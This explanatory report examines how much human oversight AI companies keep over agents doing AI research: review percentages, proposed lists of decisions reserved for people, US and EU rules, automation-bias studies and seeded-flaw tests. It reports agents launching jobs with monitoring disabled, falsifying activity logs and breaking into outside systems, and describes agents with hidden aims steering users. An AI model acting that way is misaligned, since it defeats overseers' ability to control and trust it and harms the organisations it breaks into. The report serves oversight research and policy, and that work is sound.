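The running time and the success rate don't show who makes the decisions. OpenAI's September report addresses this in one general sentence, which states that people set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

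### How little agent activity people review

The Apollo report gives two very different figures for human review. Its summary puts the share of agent activity that people review below 0.01%, while a later section puts it at about 0.0001% or less for Anthropic. The second figure can be recalculated from what Anthropic has disclosed:

- Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand.
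- The total is therefore between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week.
- People review about 50 of them, or between 0.00005% and 0.0001%.

That is one transcript in every one to two million. The summary's figure is true as an upper limit covering both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is at least 100 times too high as an estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI's disclosures imply that 0.001% to 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions reached human reviewers.

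On these numbers, OpenAI's share is between 10 and 200 times Anthropic's, but that doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful, because the figures measure different things. One company's figure covers coding sessions that its systems passed on for review, and the other's covers transcripts that people read on its most-used internal platform. Both figures count only dedicated safety review and leave out engineers who read an agent's code before using it, so people look at more of the agents' output than these percentages suggest.

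It is also unavoidable that people read only a small share of transcripts. At two minutes per transcript, reading 50 million a week would take about 42,000 people working 40 hours each. Reading only the flagged ones would take about 83 people, which a large company could afford. Whether it should hire them depends on how well the automated filter chooses the 50 transcripts that people see, which the percentage does not measure.

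### What companies would have to report

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to write a reporting standard. Companies could report confidentially to the government, publish the information, or do both, and outside assessors would check it. For decisions, the main disclosures would be these:

| Disclosure | What the company would report | What companies have published so far |
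|---|---|---|
| Automation levels | A level for each kind of task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task | Anthropic gives company-wide shares; OpenAI gives success rates by kind of task but no levels |
| Agents' resources | The computing power agents may use for experiments without approval, and their access to training runs and safety tests | Anthropic reports how it allocates computing power, which isn't the same as what agents may use without asking |
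| Reserved decisions | Every major decision that only a person may authorise | OpenAI makes a general statement; Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't named them |
| Breaches | Each case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway | Both companies have reported incidents, but without a list to compare them with |

The computing figure matters because an agent that is free to choose a research direction can do little with that freedom if it can't run experiments. An agent allowed to use a few chips for an hour can test a small idea, but one allowed to use thousands for a week could train its own model.

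The list of reserved decisions is probably the most valuable item. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that it might include large training runs, internal and external model releases, shutdowns, and any weakening of agent oversight. The last is easy to overlook. They point out that a classification of AI research tasks by the research group Epoch AI covers deciding which experiment to run next and what to ship, but not whether to relax monitoring.

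A published list of decisions reserved for people also makes it possible to identify a breach. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents launched some jobs with monitoring disabled. If OpenAI had published a list reserving that decision for people, the launches would have clearly violated it. Without a list, OpenAI can largely judge for itself how much the incident matters.

The proposal also includes planting flaws to test whether reviewers find them, and measuring how long people take to respond to an alert. These measures would show whether human review works, which a list of decisions reserved for humans can't show.

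### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

Apollo's list could reserve approval of a large training run for a person without naming that person. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have laboratories give the name. They say that any answer to "who can say no?" must include an identifiable person who is responsible for the decision, the date the arrangement began, a number that someone else can measure, and a means of stopping that has been used or tested under independent observation. A laboratory that has never tested its means of stopping should disclose that.

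An entry that met all four might read: "Since 1 March, Maria Lind, the chief scientist, has decided on every training run above our published threshold. Colleagues challenged five of her fourteen decisions, and she changed three. She stopped a run in a drill on 9 June, with outside observers present." OpenAI's statement that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems meets none of the four.

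For each entry, the laboratory would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the proposal, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It would make this record before acting and add the outcome later. The public would see a summary. Only a supervisor would receive the full evidence and the challengers' names, so that a junior researcher could object without risking punishment.

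That supervisor would be an independent team inside the laboratory, with the same access as an employee, money from a pooled fund, and the authority to halt certain actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't expect a laboratory to accept this on its own, because stopping only one company helps its rivals. They propose three stages. First, a laboratory would publish only a map of who holds each power and who can override them, which it can start doing immediately. Next, a contract among several laboratories would give the supervisor its power. Finally, a law would bind companies that refuse to sign.

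The laboratory would also publish how long it took to build and to check each new system. Suppose one model took 150 days to build and 60 to check, while the next took 70 and 60. The check takes as long as before, but the laboratory has much less time to deal with its findings before another model is ready. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved findings that build up "review debt". They don't treat any ratio between the two times as safe, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. Instead, the laboratory would publish in advance what it must finish before the next major step. Until a supervisor exists, the laboratory would record the times itself and publish its definitions.

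The two proposals work best together because Apollo's percentages would show how much a company has delegated, and the named owners would show who is responsible for the rest. Rosenbacke and colleagues drew their measures from fifty older institutions, such as referees and bank supervisors, and present the measures as principles rather than proof. Nobody has yet tried the whole scheme in an AI laboratory.

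### What current law requires

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules largely do not require specific information about Handoff. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest. It has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, which must include how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of those risks.

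A company can meet these duties without revealing how much of its research is led by AI or which decisions it reserves for people. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote into its framework that only its chief scientist may approve a large training run, and an agent approved one, the state could penalise the company. The company could later remove that promise, though it would have to publish the change and the reasons for it.

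This makes SB 53 a good place for a list of reserved decisions, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the list out. Only requiring the list would solve that problem. Pistillo and colleagues report that California's Government Operations Agency recommended a related requirement in November, that companies report automation levels. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation.

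New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, also requires a published safety framework, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An agent that bypassed human approval might cause a reportable incident, but the reporting rule would not require a company to disclose that it had chosen to let an agent act without approval.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, though the public may see only a summary. They also promise to allocate responsibility for serious risks within the company, which is fairly close to naming a decision owner. However, this responsibility covers a category of risk, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want to know who approved a particular training run.

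The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

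The companies will therefore have to choose auditors a month before they know the standards. The January document could give auditors something definite to check by requiring a list of decisions reserved for humans. If it requires only "appropriate human oversight", an auditor could confirm that a company has an oversight policy without learning much about who makes the decisions.

As of early December 2026, none of these four instruments expressly requires a company to publish its automation levels, its agents' computing budget, a list of reserved decisions or the name of each decision's owner. The FRONTIER Act would require frameworks at the federal level, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest using those frameworks for the same purpose.

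### Does disclosure change anything?

A company could report that AI leads 60% of its research, that people review one transcript in a million and that it reserves no decisions for people, and carry on as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this criticism of their own record, writing that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

Events in 2026 suggest that one company's disclosure can prompt other companies and legislators to act. After OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure also led members of Congress to propose the AI Kill Switch Act. Nobody had ordered Anthropic to search, and it might have found the cases much later if OpenAI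 had said nothing.

But these were reports of break-ins with identifiable victims. A rise in an automation figure from 26% to 40% harms nobody directly, so it is less likely to make a company or a legislature act. This is another reason to prefer the list of reserved decisions. Unlike a percentage, the list is a promise that only a person will approve certain steps, so employees who see the company break it have something specific to report.

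Outside investigators also need a legal right to examine how the company responds, so that their access doesn't depend on being invited. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, investigated the Hugging Face breach and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from OpenAI. Singh notes that the agreed scope left out how well OpenAI had investigated the breach and what it planned to fix. METR also acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite it back had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions.

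### Trade secrets

Companies have a real reason to withhold some of this information, since a rival that learned how Anthropic's agents divide their computing power between experiments might copy the method. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power goes to safety was dropped partway through.

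Because of the redactions, readers can see METR's conclusions but can do little to test them. METR did keep the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. SB 53 similarly requires a company that redacts a published document for reasons such as trade secrecy to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow.

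Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold information about governance, such as the names of decision owners, than information about capabilities. A competitor can't train a better model by knowing who approves a company's training runs. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw this distinction, concede that disclosing who holds each power also shows outsiders whom to pressure, and that a record of a decision may reveal a security weakness. It would be sensible for companies to publish the list of decisions, their owners and a summary of any breach, and to send the computing figures and technical evidence to a government assessor in confidence.

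### Flattering figures

A company that chooses its own measures can choose ones that make it look good to a particular audience. Investors may like a large number of agent workdays, while a regulator may prefer a small share of AI-led research. Since a person has to judge whether AI "led" a task or "collaborated" on it, a company could also lower its reported share of AI-led research by classifying borderline tasks as collaboration.

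Companies can improve their review figures just as easily. Anthropic could raise the number of transcripts people read from 50 a week to 5,000 by having someone glance at each for ten seconds, which would take about 14 hours. The published share would rise a hundredfold, but the company might be no safer.

Even an accurate disclosure can mislead. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public description was fair, but "about two" would have been more informative.

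The difference mattered because Anthropic uses the pace of its research as a warning sign. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR found this because it could read the private report, which is a strong argument for outside checks. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that the supervisor keep the raw logs, audit a sample of decisions and publish any change to the counting rules. They expect companies to manipulate the clocks as soon as the results matter. A fixed definition would at least make the trend harder to manipulate than a single figure, because a company that reclassified its tasks would have to explain a sudden drop.

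## How people behave when they approve AI decisions

An AI laboratory could publicly name the person who approves each training run, and an insurer could have a physician sign every refusal, without either person ever changing a result. Experiments and workplace records offer some evidence on whether approvers change results. Most of it is discouraging, though reviewers catch errors fairly well under some conditions.

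### Green's review of 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms, mostly in government. They were 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that score risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised the official's discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can provide this oversight, so Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms.

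That research found that some people trusted AI output too much and others overruled it badly. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good. American judges often overruled risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

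In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly provided or withheld a risk assessment in about 1,900 cases in which a judge had to decide on bail. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the recommendations made no statistically significant difference to how often the judge's decisions turned out to be wrong. When the judge departed from a recommendation, the decision wasn't reliably better than the one recommended.

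Green concluded that human oversight gives a false sense of security and lets agencies adopt faulty tools. He would require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. His evidence comes mainly from scores and predictions that an official can read at a glance. An AI agent produces much more for a reviewer to check, and researchers have only recently begun to test how people review that output.

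### Recruiters and bankers with discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a generic system that discriminated, and others came from a system programmed to be fair.

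The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic system and the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the generic system from discriminating. The fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that works on policy design.

EU Policy Lab (2024) reported in an earlier account that the overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice. This is compatible with the main result, although it sounds like the opposite of rubber-stamping. If recruiters follow 30% of the recommendations from each system, they ignore most of the advice but reject discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice.

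Part of the difficulty is that discrimination is often invisible in a single case. A recruiter who sees a low score for one woman can't tell whether the software marks women down in general. The recruiter would need figures for hundreds of applicants, which someone else in the company would have to collect.

### An agent with a hidden preference

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), experts who use an AI agent usually assume that it does the work while they make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption with a randomised trial. They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to study a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate whether an advisory programme made farms more productive, then recommend whether to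 expand it.

The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible answers. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels of productivity | Compare changes over time |
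| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Expand the programme | Discontinue it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent's hidden instructions required it to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

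On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the final recommendation depended on the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

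Many analysts had no view of their own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed German account, reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

The analysts' explanations mostly hid this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. If an employer had asked these analysts whether they had exercised independent judgment, their answers would probably have been sincere but misleading.

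Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86% figure as a warning about rubber-stamping at AI companies. The figure is good evidence that people defer on judgment calls, but it doesn't measure how often they approve mistakes, because neither option was wrong. An analyst with no strong view might sensibly accept a reasonable suggestion.

The design has other limits. The researchers used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. However, ordinary agents also favour some options over others. When the researchers assigned no preference, the agent picked the same five in 91% of runs. If many organisations used the same model, their analysts could reach the same conclusion and mistake it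 for independent agreement.

In the same study, the agent made the analyses much sounder, even though it also made most of the choices in them. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This result might count as a success under a law that requires a human decision for the sake of accuracy, but it should not under a law that requires one as a second opinion.

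In another experiment, some participants received advice that really was bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They had 233 people each use one of three AI advisers to make everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. One adviser was neutral, and the other two had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option.

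The misaligned advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Yet 76% to 87% of the people who used these advisers called them helpful. The users were ordinary consumers rather than trained reviewers, but the result suggests that an approver's satisfaction with an AI system is weak evidence that its advice is good.

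### Approvals at Cigna and in Claude Code

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to review payment requests. The system compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed off refusals in batches. According to the report, they refused more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

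At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken the doctors 25,000 hours. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors generally didn't read the files, though it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Cigna disputed the account, saying that PXDX used simple sorting technology rather than AI and that the reviews took place after patients had received treatment.

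Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue, but did not decide whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

Coding agents provide very different field data because their users choose how closely to supervise them. Anthropic's engineers reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. As with loan officers who nearly always agree with a credit score, the rate doesn't show how carefully people check. If 70 of 1,000 requests were harmful, a user who refused only those would have the same approval rate as one who refused 70 harmless requests and approved all the harmful ones.

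How users change with experience is more informative. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

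Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it means people voluntarily move from being in the loop to being on the loop. However, the company doesn't show that the interruptions caught the errors that mattered. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

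People also supervised complex work less closely. On Anthropic's platform for software developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Human approval may therefore be least common on the tasks that are hardest to check.

### Why approval becomes nominal

Several causes can produce the same careless approval, and they need different remedies.

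Automation bias affects even people with plenty of time and training. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. In a 2020 study cited by *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), dermatologists' accuracy also fell when researchers showed them an AI's wrong answer.

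Skilled people may be especially likely to miss something that a tool fails to flag. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool. They may have searched less thoroughly where the software had marked nothing.

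Even a reviewer who distrusts the software can't check 300 files in an afternoon. Reviewers can also waste the time they have. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. That might work for a small class, but it removes the benefit of automation and becomes impractical as the number of tests grows. Participants later proposed concentrating on cases where they expected the AI to do badly, such as unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks.

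An approver may also depend on the system's own account of the case. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to warn that an agent's work can drift from what its user wanted. A reviewer who reads only the agent's final summary may miss the drift and approve a well-written conclusion that rests on an altered data file.

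*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found a similar problem in a study of 20 professionals. They used the same AI agent to complete a data science test that a major American company uses in hiring, and described their thinking as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Because the sample was small, the study provides better evidence of how this happens than of how often it does.

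Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without the AI, some before its introduction and some after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers didn't randomly assign the patients, so something else may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, an approver could be competent when appointed and much less so a few months later, even though her qualifications hadn't changed.

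Finally, an employer can discourage people from disagreeing with the AI. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the AI not hurt the career of someone whose employer measures how many cases she completes. AI companies face a similar pressure for speed. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and an engineer who stops to read carefully increases that share.

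A warning about automation bias does not help a physician who has 1.2 seconds per case, and a reviewer whose only evidence is the agent's summary gains little from an extra hour. An organisation therefore has good reason to find out whether its reviewers lack awareness, time or evidence before it pays for training or hires more of them.

### When reviewers catch errors

In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that participants followed correct AI recommendations significantly more often than incorrect ones, even without an explanation. But participants who saw which features of a case had led to the recommendation still followed 62.5% of the incorrect ones on average.

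People seem much better at catching an AI tool's errors when they have independent information. The best field evidence comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores the risk to a child and staff decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff had information from the caller and the county's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case.

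Green acknowledges this study as an exception to his general finding. The exception is important because the staff were making real decisions, the errors were accidental, and the staff had no special reason to expect them. An insurer's physician with the patient's full history and time to read it would have some of the same advantages.

Reviewers can stop deliberate harm too. In a case described by Britain's AI Security Institute, a human reviewer refused a malicious code change.

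Subject knowledge helps in some settings. Anthropic's research on Claude Code found that experts in the task's field succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, while coding skill made less difference. In the study of 20 professionals, experts more often left the test unfinished so that they could break it into parts and scrutinise the agent's output. A good approver should work this way, but an employer who rewards completed work would rate those experts below their less careful colleagues.

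Expertise gave much less protection in the farming trial. According to ITHome, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The difference may be that experts can use what they know to spot an invalid calculation, but have no reason to stop at a reasonable choice between two methods. Approvers may therefore be better at refusing a plainly wrong action than at noticing that an agent has steered them toward one of several acceptable ones.

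### Changes that researchers have tested

One of the better-tested remedies is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such designs with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for a meal. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice significantly less often with these designs than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation, though they still sometimes followed it. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a software company that relies on customer satisfaction would have a reason to remove those designs.

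Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or present the best argument for each option. They haven't yet tested whether either change would reduce the 86%. For the invoice agent, the finance manager might have to record whether the bank details look right before she sees the agent's recommendation.

Explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes. When a maze was hard and checking the answer unaided took a lot of effort, explanations that reduced that effort also reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. By this reasoning, a link to the supplier's registered bank account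 should help the finance manager more than a paragraph about why the agent is confident.

Explanations can also address bias directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole. In varying order, each participant made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and an explanation that indicated whether its bias was low or high. As the title states, the explanations made decisions fairer. Unlike the Joint Research Centre's professionals, these participants didn't have to infer bias from individual cases. The method depends on somebody having measured the bias correctly beforehand.

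Training can show people an AI system's mistakes as well as its successes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated assistant. Students who experienced the assistant's failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned that it could fail. Even so, they didn't check everything they should have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people who oversee AI also practice on cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

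Developers can reduce the number of requests that people have to approve. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that running Claude Code in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with restricted access to files and the internet, had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. This gives users more time for each remaining decision, but Anthropic did not measure the quality of those decisions, so the figure does not show whether users take the extra time.

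In a Swedish trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary breast cancer screening or to screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and generally two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, and they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in ordinary screening.

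The software also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from assigning the radiologists differently. The trial does show that people can do fewer reviews without missing more, at least when a person still looks at every case and the software is good at identifying which cases need a second look.

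## Testing whether authority is still held

The researchers in these experiments knew which answers were wrong, so they could count how many people accepted them. A regulator inspecting a working system usually doesn't know this, and has to infer from the approvers' records alone whether anyone could have refused.

Testing whether a person still holds authority is hard because authority is a capacity, which she can have without ever using it. Suppose two finance managers each approve 500 payments in a month, and every payment is genuine. One reads each file and would refuse a bad payment, while the other clicks Approve without looking. The outcomes in their logs are the same because no case arose where they would have acted differently. To tell them apart, an inspector has to wait for a real error or create one.

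Vague promises make it harder to test whether people still hold authority over an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. "People remain in control", for example, is too vague for that. An outsider could test a more specific claim, such as "our reviewers catch 95% of sabotaged code changes, and whoever is on duty can halt a run within ten minutes".

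### Policies, logs and review times

A written policy shows who is supposed to hold a power. An inspector can check whether that person still works at the company and whether her account has a working Reject button. But Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on research about institutions, warn that organisations may adopt procedures that make them look legitimate without following those procedures in practice. The inspector would learn more by trying to send an unapproved payment through a test account than by reading the policy.

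Logs show which account approved what, and when. They can disprove a company's story, for example by showing that a payment went out before anyone approved it. But logs can also be false, as when OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the system that monitors an agent, never the agent itself, to write the record. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record AI activity as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems may cover up misbehaviour.

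Accurate logs are useful only if someone finds the right entries. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins by Claude models because the AI agent doing the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

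Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but a Claude model may share blind spots with the Claude models it checks.

Review times are better evidence that a review was nominal than that it was real. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds is too short for reading a medical file, but twenty minutes could mean careful study or a file left open while the reviewer did something else. Companies that want to rebut Colorado's presumption have a reason to collect long review times, and reviewers can easily produce them. Comparing one reviewer's times across different cases is less likely to mislead by accident. If the finance manager spends 40 seconds on a repeat order for stationery and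 40 seconds on an €80,000 bill with new bank details, she probably isn't examining either.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI system errs in 2% of cases, and each reviewer sees 10,000 of its decisions, including 200 errors. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 200. A reviewer who rejects 2% of cases at random also rejects about 200, but only about four of them are errors, so she lets about 196 errors through and blocks about 196 sound decisions.

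Both reviewers have an override rate of 2%. Their results diverge once a tester secretly adds 50 cases with known flaws.

| Reviewer | Override rate on the 10,000 cases | Real errors caught, out of 200 | Sound decisions rejected, out of 9,800 | Seeded flaws caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2% | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| Rejects 2% at random | 2% | About 4 | About 196 | About 1 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 200 | 9,800 | 50 |

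The problem in the last row also affects the test with seeded flaws. A reviewer who rejects every case gets a perfect score on them, so a tester also needs to know how many sound cases each reviewer rejects.

Counting how often people stop a system has a similar weakness. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent stops may come from vigilant supervisors or from poor work earlier in the process. They think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is the most informative measure. It is an improvement because an inspector can read the challenges. A company could still inflate the number by raising trivial objections and making trivial changes, so the inspector would need to read a sample.

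### Planting known errors

In a seeded flaw test, a tester secretly places known errors among real cases to measure how many the reviewers catch. For the invoice agent, the tester might copy a real supplier's invoice and replace the bank details. If the finance manager approves it, a block at the bank must stop the money from leaving. Someone therefore has to list the planted cases and keep the list hidden from both her and the agent.

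A few test cases are enough to identify the worst reviewers. Someone who rejects 2% of cases at random has an eight in a million chance (0.02³) of catching all three of three planted flaws.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their agents' work and publish the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Companies would also plant flawed proposals among the major decisions they reserve for people, and report how many the approvers override.

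Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures of varying severity into real records of agents' work. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who receive the monitors' warnings. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step or the AI summaries that feed it, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

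### Airport screeners and clinical laboratories

Pistillo and colleagues note that two American industries already test people this way. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners spot them. Each test takes seconds and endangers nobody, so the agency can run many of them.

The projected images test only how well screeners read an X-ray. Undercover testers, who carry mock weapons and explosives through a checkpoint, test the whole process. In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests. An AI company that put flawed transcripts directly into its reviewers' queue would likewise test only how well the reviewers read transcripts. To test the whole process, it could plant a backdoor in an agent's work and see whether anybody noticed.

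Clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the testing body knows but hasn't disclosed, and they face sanctions for poor results. For most tests the rules cover, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year and must get at least four right. Staff must handle the samples like patients' samples and may not compare answers with another laboratory before the deadline.

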